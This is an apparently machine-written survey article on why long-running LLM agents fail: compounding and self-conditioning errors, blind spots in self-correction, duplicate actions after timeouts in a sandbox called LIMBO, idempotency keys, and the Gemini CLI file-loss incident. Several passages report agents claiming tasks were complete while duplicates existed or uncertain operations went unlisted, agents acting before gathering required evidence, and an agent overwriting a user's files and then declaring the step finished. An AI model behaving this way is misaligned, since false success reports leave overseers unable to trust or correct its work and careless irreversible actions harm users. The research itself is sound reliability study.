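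Studies appear to disagree on whether an agent's error rate stays constant during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant rate of failure per minute of human working time fitted agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks. He later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the rate probably falls during a task instead. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that the accuracy of individual steps dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

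Both can be true because Ord's rate covers only runs that have not failed yet, whereas an average over all steps includes those after the first error. If an agent gets 10 per cent of steps wrong on half its tasks and 0.1 per cent on the other half, the hard tasks fail early and drop out of the count. The failure rate among the remaining runs then falls, although the agent hasn't improved. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and suggests that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly.

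### The running-sum experiment

To study what happens after an error, Sinha and colleagues used a task in which a model could fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly. They gave the model a dictionary that assigns a number between -99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is -31 and "doubt" is -64, the correct replies are 88, 57 and -7. The task requires no planning, because each word determines the next step, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary stays in the context.

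Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. By the formula above, that corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5 per cent per turn. Models were close to perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. They slowly got worse when they had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number.

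The accuracy of individual turns also declined as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if its new total followed from the model's previous total, even if that previous total was wrong, so one mistake didn't automatically make every later turn incorrect. Accuracy might have declined because the models struggled with the growing length of the context, or because their own mistakes in that context led to more mistakes.

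To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with a set containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier reply was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong replies, although the length stayed about the same. They call this second effect self-conditioning.

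Larger models did much better on long tasks. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they too got worse when the history contained errors, so size alone did not remove self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn in training to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a series of careless answers is likely to be followed by another. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples, which larger models do better.

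Self-conditioning cannot explain the first mistake in a run, because the history contains no mistakes before then. The collapse within 15 turns must therefore have other causes. Self-conditioning does no further harm on a task that a single error ruins, but it matters on tasks where the agent could still recover from an error or where the damage depends on the number of errors.

### Inheriting a mistake and making a new one

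Suppose the agent doing the rename types `compute_totals` instead of `compute_total` in `orders.py`, then copies that spelling into every caller. The later edits are inherited mistakes, because they are wrong but follow correctly from the first. If the first mistake also made the agent more likely to skip a file, that would be self-conditioning. Many measurements combine the two effects.

*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on chains of tool calls in which each result determines both the next tool and its input. On chains of six calls, Llama-3.1-8B made 57 per cent of calls correctly when the history before each call was correct, but only 18 per cent when it continued from its own history. Its own earlier mistakes thus reduced its accuracy by 69 per cent. However, the standard scoring compares every call with one reference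 sequence, and an agent that leaves that sequence cannot return to it, because the tools compute the values it would need from numbers it cannot see. None of the 869 calls made after a mistake matched the reference.

Noorain and colleagues then rescored the same runs, counting a call as correct if it was right for the value the agent actually held. Under this scoring, accuracy after a mistake was 15 per cent lower than before it for Llama-3.1-8B and 32 per cent lower for another small model, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Most of the apparent collapse had come from calls that were right for a wrong value carried over from an earlier step. Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps, so the experiment cannot show how it would respond to one.

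An inherited error can persist even when the correct value is easy to compute. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, number a long series of records, and it never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number in one of its replies by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number without detecting the error. When Serval repeated the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The model added 1 correctly throughout, so this is not self-conditioning in the sense of the running-sum experiment. The result doesn't contradict that experiment either, because adding 1 is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total.

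Copying might explain some repeated mistakes. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) shows small models a failed tool call and its error message. The failed call was never the model's most likely next action beforehand, but it was afterwards on a large fraction of the test items. A follow-up with game-playing models, *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), found that recording a failed move made it more likely if the model would never have chosen it, but less likely, though not by enough, if it was the model's own natural mistake. Experiments that insert errors a model would not have made may therefore exaggerate the problem. Literal copying also doesn't explain the running-sum results well, since the correct total changes on nearly every turn.

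It is harder to tell how often self-conditioning occurs in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and looked for agents that repeated an earlier mistake until the task failed. They estimate that this happened in roughly 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions for general assistants, 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. One WebShop agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

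These figures are weak evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. The pattern includes inefficient plans and misjudged progress, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a step in such a task counts as a mistake is partly a matter of opinion. An agent may also repeat a useless search because it has no better idea, and would then have done the same with a clean history. Nobody checked this by restarting the runs without the earlier mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews evidence that error rates rise after earlier errors, but it also treats the idea that errors amplify over a run as a working hypothesis.

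### Why reasoning models escaped

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every reply in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct results, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. Alternatively, removing earlier reasoning from the context may help, because the model then has to think about each turn afresh. They also read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to previous answers. To get the right total after many wrong ones, a model has to go back to the words and the dictionary and add everything up again. The file-lock experiments showed that reasoning also helps models work out a changing state, but here it may have worked mainly by letting the models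 ignore their past answers.

Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop them from getting worse when their history contained flawed reasoning. Instructing them to recheck the previous total before each turn helped at first, but the extra text soon filled the context. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from the same instruction and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

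Reasoning also does not protect a model from mistakes within the reasoning itself. *FoE* (2026) traces how a wrong value or assumption early in a reasoning text leads to more errors later in the same text. Attempts at correction often changed the wording but kept the wrong value. In the running-sum task, the harness deleted the reasoning after each turn, so such an error could reach the next turn only through the answer.

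Another remedy was to show the model only its most recent turns. This improved Gemma 3 12B's performance, and showing fewer turns improved it more. The reasoning models did nearly the opposite. They ignored their old totals and went back to the original inputs, whereas a model that sees only the last few turns has to rely on its latest total.

Starting again from the inputs works if they are all still in the context and there are not too many of them. Hiding the agent's earlier steps works if the latest result is correct and contains everything the agent needs. Many tasks meet one of these conditions. An agent that has miscounted the callers of `get_total` can search again, and an agent that has written a poor summary can discard it and reread the document.

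An agent cannot start afresh if its earlier steps changed something outside the conversation. If it has already run a script that adds 5 per cent to every price in a database, working out the task again from the user's request would lead it to run the script twice. Compaction may also have removed the inputs it needs to redo the work. Other earlier decisions had several reasonable answers, and the agent has to stick to the one it chose. If it named a new database column `order_total`, it has to keep using that name, but reconsidering the question could lead it to a different one. In all of these cases, the agent has to find out what it did earlier, even if it distrusts its earlier statements.

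### Correcting one's own output

An agent has to recognise an earlier mistake before it can repair it. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that self-correction worked on tasks with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, but that many experiments without such feedback had failed.

A model may miss its own error because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't apply what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In one printed example, a model whose reply says that 1 + 1 is 3 simply stops there, but the model objects when the user makes the same claim. Tsui's score compares how often the model reaches the right answer in the two conditions:

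$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in its own reply})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 20 per cent of its own would score 75 per cent. Fourteen open models that do not reason before answering averaged 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, scored 41.4 per cent.

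The models could correct these errors, but they needed a cue. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In common collections of example answers, the median answer contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", whereas answers written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning model cut its blind spot by 76 per cent. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or did slightly better on their own errors than on the user's.

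The 64.5 per cent figure covers errors that Tsui inserted, so it doesn't measure the share of mistakes that models miss in normal use. He also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors came from the user, the models fixed between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them. That is a lower bound on the share they could have caught, because a model that failed in both conditions may still have had the knowledge to fix the error.

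Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested how models respond to their own wrong claims when they see them again under another label. They left a false intermediate result in the model's reasoning, repeated it word for word as a user's message, a tool result or a stored memory, and asked the model to check its work. The share of replies that explicitly rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in ten of twelve combinations of model and subject, though each combination had only 30 problems. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning hardly helped, so the label mattered, not just the repetition. Reasoning models had less room to improve, and DeepSeek-R1 rejected the claim every time under every label.

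The new labels did not significantly change how often the final answers were right. Many models had worked out the correct result without marking the earlier one as wrong. This is good enough for an arithmetic problem but may not be for an agent, because the wrong number could already be in a configuration file. An agent that silently switches to the right number has no particular reason to fix the file.

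*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its work in a separate session, where the work no longer appears as its own output. This could make errors easier to spot, but the paper does not measure the blind spot directly.

### When the mistake is still in the world

If old mistakes in the context cause new ones, the harness could rewrite the history so that the old mistakes no longer appear in it. This would be harmless in the running-sum task, which has no state outside the history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on a task where the mistake has also changed something outside the context.

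In one experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by querying tools and committing a value to each slot. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of the original runs, and in 393 of those the grid still held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. The experimenters stopped runs at 319 points after an agent had committed a wrong value. They restored the grid exactly, including the wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from one of four histories. They then measured how many of the next few unfinished or wrong slots ended up correct.

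| History the agent sees | Slots correct |
|---|---|
| Original, including the mistake | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note that identifies the mistake and gives the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten, as if the agent had set the right value | 43.7% |

The two lower rows contain the same correct value but had opposite effects. Compared with the original history, where the error was visible, the rewritten history lowered the score by 8 points for GPT-5.5 and 5 points for Claude Sonnet 5, which ran with extended reasoning switched off. One plausible explanation is that agents treat the history as a list of what is already done and do not return to a slot that appears finished. This can account for only part of the loss, because most of it came from slots that the rewritten step didn't mention. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for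 the loss in those slots.

Deleting a failed step from an agent's context can also lead the agent to repeat it. Pakhomov and colleagues note that in the live runs of *Feedback That Backfires*, small models repeated the failed call most often when they retried from a context without it. A record of the failure can make a model more likely to repeat it, but that record is also the model's only evidence that the call does not work.

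The truthful note is hard to use in practice because someone has to know the right value. In a separate test, a note that only identified the mistake had no clear effect, while a note with just the right value kept most of the benefit. The note and the rewritten step also differed in their apparent source, as well as in whether they kept the history true. The note arrived as a user's message and the rewritten step appeared as the agent's own action, and the results of Tsui and of Chen and colleagues suggest that models respond more readily to a correction from a user. Testing a false note and a truthful rewritten step would separate the two influences, but Pakhomov and colleagues tested neither. Their agents were also limited to 24 further steps, and 71 per cent of the continuations used them all, so some might have repaired more of the grid with more steps.

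## Knowing whether an action took effect

In the meal-plan experiment, a tool confirmed that each wrong value had been set, so the agent could be sure that its action had gone through. Often an agent can't be sure of this. After a timeout, as in Li's standard case, a request may have failed, may have succeeded or may still be on its way. If the agent was charging a customer €40, sending the request again may charge the customer twice, while giving up may leave the company unpaid.

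Before repeating a request to charge a customer, a careful agent lists the customer's charges and tries again only if the charge is missing. This check works if the request was lost or the charge has already gone through, but it fails if the request is still on its way, because the charge isn't in the list yet but will go through later.

Programmers have an older remedy that doesn't require checking whether the first request worked. The agent attaches a label to the request, called an idempotency key, such as "invoice-1047-charge". The service stores every key it has handled, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the original result without charging again. The agent can then safely repeat the request any number of times, provided it always uses the same key and the service supports keys.

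### The LIMBO sandbox

Li built a sandbox called LIMBO to test when each remedy works and whether agents use it. LIMBO simulates six services (social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment) and logs every effect in a ledger that the agent cannot see. A typical task is to announce a release on two platforms, open a ticket with links to the posts and email a summary. Each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once. A program grades the run from the ledger and counts a duplicate even if the agent later undid it, because a customer who is refunded for a second charge was still charged twice.

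Only billing and one social platform accept idempotency keys. The list of a customer's charges is always up to date, but an email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, and one platform has no list of posts. The agent can let time pass on a simulated clock or ask a human operator, who looks up what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent reports a status and lists any operations whose outcome it isn't certain about.

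In each disturbed run, LIMBO applies one of twelve faults to one chosen action. Eight of these faults leave the agent uncertain or mislead it.

| What the agent sees | What happens | A safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing | Check, then send again |
| Timeout | The action succeeded, the reply got lost | Check, then leave it |
| Timeout | The action succeeds 90 seconds after the request | Send again with the same key, or wait and ask the operator |
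| Timeout | The action succeeds after 40 seconds to 2 hours | Send again with the same key |
| Server error | Nothing | Check, then send again |
| Server error | The action succeeded | Check, then leave it |
| Timeout on a batch | Half the batch went through | Check, then send only the rest |
| Success | The action happened twice | Attach a key from the start |

The other four faults, such as a rate limit or a renamed field, come with an error that clearly shows nothing happened. Agents hardly ever duplicated anything after these faults.

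Li ran nine models from five companies in a simple agent loop and several models in three production harnesses: GitHub's Copilot CLI, Hermes and OpenAI's Codex CLI. He graded 25,930 runs in all.

### When a check settles the matter

The table gives the percentage of simple-loop runs with a duplicate. The first column of figures covers lost replies, misleading server errors and half-finished batches, where an immediate check can reveal what happened.

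| Model | A check can settle it | Request still in flight | Request delivered twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |

GPT-4.1, the ninth model, completed only 87 per cent of its runs and did worst throughout. Li counts the first six models in the table as frontier models. In the textbook case, where a request succeeded but its reply was lost in a timeout, these six checked before acting and duplicated the request in 0.5 per cent of runs. Their duplication rate was 8 per cent when the service returned a server error for an action it had carried out, 56 per cent when the request was still in flight, and 74 per cent when the request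 was delivered twice.

The first column measures something close to tracking, because one lookup would have given the agent the evidence it needed. An agent that created a duplicate either didn't look or misused what it found. On these faults, the choice of model accounts for 53 per cent of the variation in duplicates that Li's analysis could explain. On the other two faults, it accounts for 8 per cent, and 81 per cent comes from what Li calls the tool contract, which covers whether the service accepts a key and how an agent can look up the result.

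Double delivery shows the contract's influence most clearly. The network delivers two copies of one request to the service, but the agent sees an ordinary success message and so has nothing to react to. The near-identical figures in that column therefore depend much more on the mix of tools in LIMBO than on the models.

Li also tested whether agents could tell from a timeout if the request had gone through. He compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether it had. The agent's first move after the timeout was the same in 87 per cent of these pairs, compared with 82 per cent of pairs in which the situation was identical, so the agents evidently couldn't tell the difference.

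The good results depend partly on the instruction to act exactly once. When Li removed it, the duplicate rate on faults where a check can show whether the action took effect rose from 4 to 7 per cent for frontier models and from 29 to 51 per cent for weaker ones. Many real requests contain no such instruction, because people think it's obvious that they want only one email sent.

### When a careful check misleads

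In one of Li's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a release on LinkedIn, and its request to publish the post timed out. The agent listed the latest posts, didn't find its own, posted again and checked the list again. It then opened a ticket, sent an email and reported the task as completed. Every step was sensible given what the agent could see, but the original request went through 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so LinkedIn had two announcements.

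Some agents waited before trying again, but they measured the wait from the error rather than from when the request went through. An email takes up to two minutes to appear in the Sent folder after the service sends it. If a delayed request goes through at 90 seconds, the message may not be visible until 210 seconds, so an agent that waits two minutes from the error doesn't find the message and sends a second copy. All 123 runs in which an agent waited at least a minute and then repeated the request ended with a duplicate. Nearly all of them involved a list or folder with this kind of lag.

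The middle column of the table shows that the model still matters when a request is in flight, because an agent can decline to guess. In a run of the same kind of LinkedIn task, GPT-6 Astra checked the list and then asked the operator instead of posting again, and only one post appeared. Among 84 runs in which the agent never repeated the delayed request, about 99 per cent ended with exactly one effect. Asking works especially well in LIMBO because the operator always tells the truth and 15 minutes is far longer than the 90-second delay. A real colleague who looked after ten seconds would see the same empty list as the agent.

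Agents asked for help mostly when they had no way to check whether an action had taken effect. For posts on the platform without a list, frontier models asked the operator in 87 per cent of runs in which the action had succeeded or was about to. Their duplicate rate for these posts was 13 per cent. For actions that had no keys but could be looked up, it was 28 per cent where the records were always current and 31 per cent where they lagged. Li concludes that a lookup that can't show delayed effects was worse than none, since agents trusted it. The 13 per cent comes from a single platform, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is plausible that agents would trust such a lookup, because an empty list can seem to show that the action failed.

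Agents showed no sign of extra caution with irreversible actions. In 9.6 per cent of runs with an irreversible action, such as sending an email, they responded to an ambiguous error by repeating the action without checking whether it had taken effect. The rate for reversible actions was 6.3 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Why checking alone cannot be enough

Li proves that even a better model can't find a better way of checking whether a request took effect, unless it knows how long a request can stay in flight. His argument compares two worlds in which the agent sends a request without a key and the request times out at $t_0$. The request never takes effect in $W_{\text{absent}}$, while in $W_{\text{late}}$ it takes effect at $t_0 + \delta$.

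Suppose an agent's actions depend only on what it observes, and that in $W_{\text{absent}}$ it always finishes the job within time $T$. The original request is lost in that world, so the agent can finish only by sending another at some time $t_r \le t_0 + T$.

Now put the same agent in $W_{\text{late}}$, with a delay longer than $T$ plus the lag $\lambda$ of the lookup. Then

$$t_r \le t_0 + T < t_0 + \delta.$$

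Up to $t_r$, the original request has had no effect in either world, so every lookup returns the same result in both. The agent has seen the same timeout and empty lists, so it sends a second request at $t_r$, as it did in the other world. The original request goes through later, and the customer pays twice.

Suppose an agent always resolves a failed payment within ten minutes, and new charges take up to two minutes to appear in the list. If a request stays in flight for more than twelve minutes, the agent has to decide what to do before it can know whether the charge will go through. Looking more often or reasoning for longer doesn't help, because the argument holds however the agent decides.

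The proof also points to three possible changes. The agent can give up the guarantee that it will always finish, and sometimes stop and say that it doesn't know. If requests are guaranteed to stay in flight for no longer than $\Delta$, the agent can wait until $t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$ and then trust the lookup. Or the service can use a key to make repeated requests harmless. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including the delayed original and any copy the network adds, so at most one takes effect. If the agent keeps sending until it gets a reply, at least one takes effect. This argument is Li's second proof, and it covers all the outcomes in LIMBO, as long as the service honours the key and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

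### Waiting compared with keys

Li measured both remedies on requests that were still in flight. In the waiting conditions, the harness held back any repeated request until a set time plus the documented lag had passed since the original, then checked whether the original had taken effect. The table shows how often the task ended with every effect having happened exactly once, and the average simulated time per run.

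| Remedy | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% (2.9 min) | 34% (2.8 min) |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% (3.2 min) | 42% (2.9 min) |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% (6.2 min) | 67% (6.1 min) |
| Wait 1 hour | not tested | 84% (49.9 min) |
| Keys available for every action | 91% (0.9 min) | 92% (0.9 min) |

Waiting works very well when the delay is short and known, and it beats keys in the first column. But when a few requests take much longer than the rest, waiting an hour still leaves more duplicates than using keys. The exact figures depend on the range of delays Li chose, and real services seldom document their delay ranges.

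Across all the faults in the comparison, making keys available for every action cut the duplicate rate of four models from 28 to 4 per cent. The only instruction to use them was a line in the tool descriptions, but the agents attached a key in 98 per cent of the disturbed runs. Li examined 490 cases in which an agent with access to keys repeated a request that was still in flight. In 432 cases the agent reused its original key, and none of these produced a duplicate. In 56 it hadn't attached a key to the first attempt, and 68 per cent of those went wrong. Attaching a key takes some foresight, because the agent has to do it before anything has failed.

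The agent made up a new key for the second attempt in only two of the 490 cases, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one. A new key defeats the purpose, because the service treats the two requests as different. Reusing a key is a simple test of whether an earlier action shapes a later one, and the agents passed it almost every time. However, the runs were short and the agents had the key in their context. A harness that shortened the history could remove the key.

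### Leaving the check to the harness

The harness can also check whether an action took effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a wrapper that tests whether the intended result exists after a tool call ends ambiguously. The test returns yes, no or unknown. The wrapper retries the call only after a "no", using the same key as the first attempt. The test has to cover every part of the result. If it checked only that an invoice record exists, it would pass a record that lacks its amount.

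The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks, activating a customer account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 per cent on the customer task and from 76 to 20 per cent on the invoice task. But they had instructed the unwrapped agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The comparison therefore shows how much harm blind retries do, but not how an agent behaves without those instructions. The study used one small model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, with 25 runs in each condition.

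Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also tested a version that checked but never retried. It produced duplicates in about 20 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for the full wrapper, and succeeded in 80 per cent, compared with 72. The samples are small enough that the order could easily reverse, but the check seems to account for most of the wrapper's benefit.

When Li added a similar wrapper to his agents, it made hardly any difference to frontier models, which already check whether their actions took effect. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the task without duplicates in 77 per cent of disturbed runs, with or without the wrapper. MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, the weakest of the four models in this test, improved from 59 to 62 per cent with it.

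A more elaborate version of the wrapper raised MAI-Code to 76 per cent. It attached keys where services accepted them, checked again after the documented lag and notified the model when an outcome was unknown. But it made GPT-6 Sol worse on requests still in flight, where duplicates rose from 50 to 71 per cent. The wrapper's message included a statement that it would verify before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3 per cent of runs instead of 12, and relied on a check that could not detect the delayed request either.

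Harnesses can do more damage by silently retrying requests, as ordinary network software often does. When Li's harness automatically repeated requests after timeouts and server errors, the share of runs in which each effect occurred exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent. The model never saw the failed attempt, so it had no reason to suspect a duplicate. The production harnesses Li tested did not have this problem, and their overall duplicate rates of 27 to 30 per cent were close to the simple loop's 26 per cent.

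### What the agents reported

In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of them. In 80 per cent it also left the list of uncertain operations empty, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for a problem.

The agent couldn't have prevented much of this. Li's counts imply that about 85 per cent of the duplicates came from requests that were still in progress (where a check at the time of the error couldn't help) or that the network delivered twice (where no error appeared). The 90 per cent is not the rate at which agents conceal known mistakes.

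An agent that retries after a timeout can still report what it knows, even if it can't tell what happened. Its context shows that it sent the same request twice and got no answer to the first. In the LinkedIn case, a careful agent would have reported that the first attempt timed out, that the post wasn't in the list when it looked, that it then posted again, and that someone should check for a second copy in a few minutes. The report form had a field for this information.

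Double delivery is more excusable because the agent received a plain success message, and in most jobs nobody expects it to investigate one. Even so, its claim that "the customer paid once" was inaccurate. It could accurately have said "the service confirmed the charge." Where a current list of payments exists, checking it after the charge should have revealed the second payment in time for a refund, though too late to prevent it.

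The agents had no such excuse for the remaining duplicates, about 15 per cent. In one of these runs, GPT-5.4 mini got a server error when it sent an email. It sent the email again without checking the Sent folder and reported success, although the first copy had gone out. Li doesn't break down the false reports by fault, so we can't tell from his figures how many left out a timeout the agent had seen. Leaving out a timeout would matter even more in a report on days of engineering work, because nobody is going to retrace that work step by step.

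### Using what earlier actions returned

Once an action has succeeded, later steps may need its result. If an agent refunds a customer and the service returns the refund number R42, the email to the customer has to contain R42, not a number from another refund or a plausible one that the agent made up.

SafeActBench, the benchmark in *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), has 656 cases from areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In 264 of them, the agent must carry out two or more dependent actions. A program checks that the agent established the necessary facts before each action, waited for any earlier actions that action depended on, and used the values they actually returned.

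They tested five models, each in two harnesses. On workflows where each action follows from the one before, the best combination (DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its own harness) succeeded in 65.2 per cent of runs and the worst (GLM-5.2 in ZCode) in 12.1 per cent. On workflows with branches, success rates ranged from 34.1 to 65.9 per cent. A run fails even if the agent did the right thing, when it didn't first look up a required fact, so the failure rate can overstate how many workflows ended badly.

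The scores also combine several kinds of failure, and Lin and colleagues give no separate rate for using a wrong or invented result. The closest figure is how often the agent reached an action with a requirement still unmet, which Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did in 36.4 per cent of linear workflow runs. The unmet requirement could be an earlier result or an ordinary fact that the agent never looked up. In 27.3 per cent of the linear workflow runs, the agent carried out at least one action but the workflow failed, so a customer could, for example, receive a refund without being told.

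Results for single actions suggest that agents usually go wrong before they act. When agents gathered all the required evidence first, nine of the ten combinations succeeded in at least 93 per cent of runs. But agents acted too early in 37 to 67 per cent of the runs in which they acted. Poor judgement of what the evidence allowed doesn't fully explain this. On one set of 100 cases, three combinations judged a proposed action correctly 95 to 99 per cent of the time when given all the evidence, but completed the same tasks on their own only 28 to 52 per cent of the time. Completing a task is harder because the agent must both find the evidence and construct the action.

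In another experiment, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable. The agent should look for the record and, when it can't find it, not act. Three combinations still acted in 46.5 to 53.5 per cent of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that should have returned the record, though perhaps only after acting. If it called the tool first, it then acted without confirmation, much as agents in LIMBO treated an empty list as permission to resend a request.

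### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025 a product manager named Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had destroyed his files after a command to create a folder failed. This widely known story rests on his account. According to a comment in a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, he had warned readers that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had written the technical explanation with the help of AI. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, notes that the original post has since disappeared. The sequence below is therefore likely but not established.

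Slashdot, quoting Mashable, reports that Gupta wanted to move his coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and put the contents in a new subfolder. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent pointed out that it couldn't rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating a new one and moving the files there. Its command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed.

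It then moved the files one at a time. When the destination isn't an existing folder, the Windows `move` command renames the file, as tldr's *move* documents. The first file would have taken the name meant for the folder, and each later file would have taken the same name and replaced the one before it, until only the last was left. This fits the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which records that the moves overwrote all but one file. The command has an option that stops it from asking before it overwrites a file, and it's unclear whether the agent used that option or got past the question in some other way.

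In Vanlightly's account, the agent listed the original folder after the moves, found it empty and declared this part of the work finished. When Gupta asked it to undo the change, it couldn't find the files and then concluded that the command to create the destination folder had "likely failed silently".

If this is what happened, the agent could have found out right away that the folder was missing, whereas the outcome of a delayed payment can't be known until later. Either the failed command returned an error that the agent overlooked, or it returned nothing useful and the agent didn't look for the folder. The agent's final check was of the original folder, which would have been empty whether the files had arrived safely or overwritten one another. Listing the *new* folder would have shown which had happened, but to prevent the loss, the agent had to list it before the first move.

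## Predicting what an action will do

Gupta's agent could also have avoided the loss by working out, before the first move, what the command would do if the folder didn't exist. A check shows what an action has already done, so the agent has to predict the effects of an irreversible action before taking it.

### Choosing by imagined outcomes

Some harnesses make prediction a separate step, called lookahead. The model proposes several actions, writes down what it expects to see after each one, and then uses those predictions to rate the actions. The harness runs the action with the highest rating. Halfway through the rename, the options might be to run the tests or to edit `invoice.py`. If the model predicts that the tests will fail because `invoice.py` still calls `get_total`, it should give the edit a higher rating.

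*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) traces the idea to RAP, a 2023 method that searched through a language model's own predictions. In 2025, WebDreamer applied the idea to agents that use websites by having the model describe what each candidate action would lead to. It raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 26 to 37 per cent on one set of web tasks. WMA, also from 2025, trained a separate model to make the predictions.

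The developers of these systems credited the gains to the model's knowledge of how its environment responds. Chen and Chen doubted this because the supporting tests had removed the predictions entirely, which also removed a piece of text about each candidate action that might help even when the prediction is wrong. The WMA results gave another reason for doubt. The agent chose far better when it saw the true outcome of every candidate, but predictions from an untrained model could leave it worse off than having none.

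### Accurate predictions and self-written ones

Chen and Chen tested lookahead in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household chores. Its rules are written in a formal language, so a planning program can find the shortest way to finish a task from any state. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be one plus the number of steps in the shortest plan for finishing the task after action $a$ is taken in state $s$. A choice is correct if no other candidate has a lower $Q^*$.

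They collected 1,590 decisions with four candidates each. One candidate was the planner's own action, two were other possible actions, and one was an action that the agent couldn't carry out at that moment, such as taking an object from a cupboard it had walked away from. Random guessing would be right about 26 per cent of the time. The model rated each candidate from 1 to 9, and its score was the average rating, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each digit:

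$$s_k = \sum_{r=1}^{9} r \cdot P(r \mid h, a_k, n_k).$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a_k$ is the candidate action, and $n_k$ is a note placed beside it. Chen and Chen varied only the note. Some notes were placebos, which look like a prediction but lack its content. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Note beside each candidate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
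| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral filler of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Purpose of the action, no prediction | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Own predictions, shuffled among candidates | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True outcome, newly visible objects hidden | 74.8 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| True outcome | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

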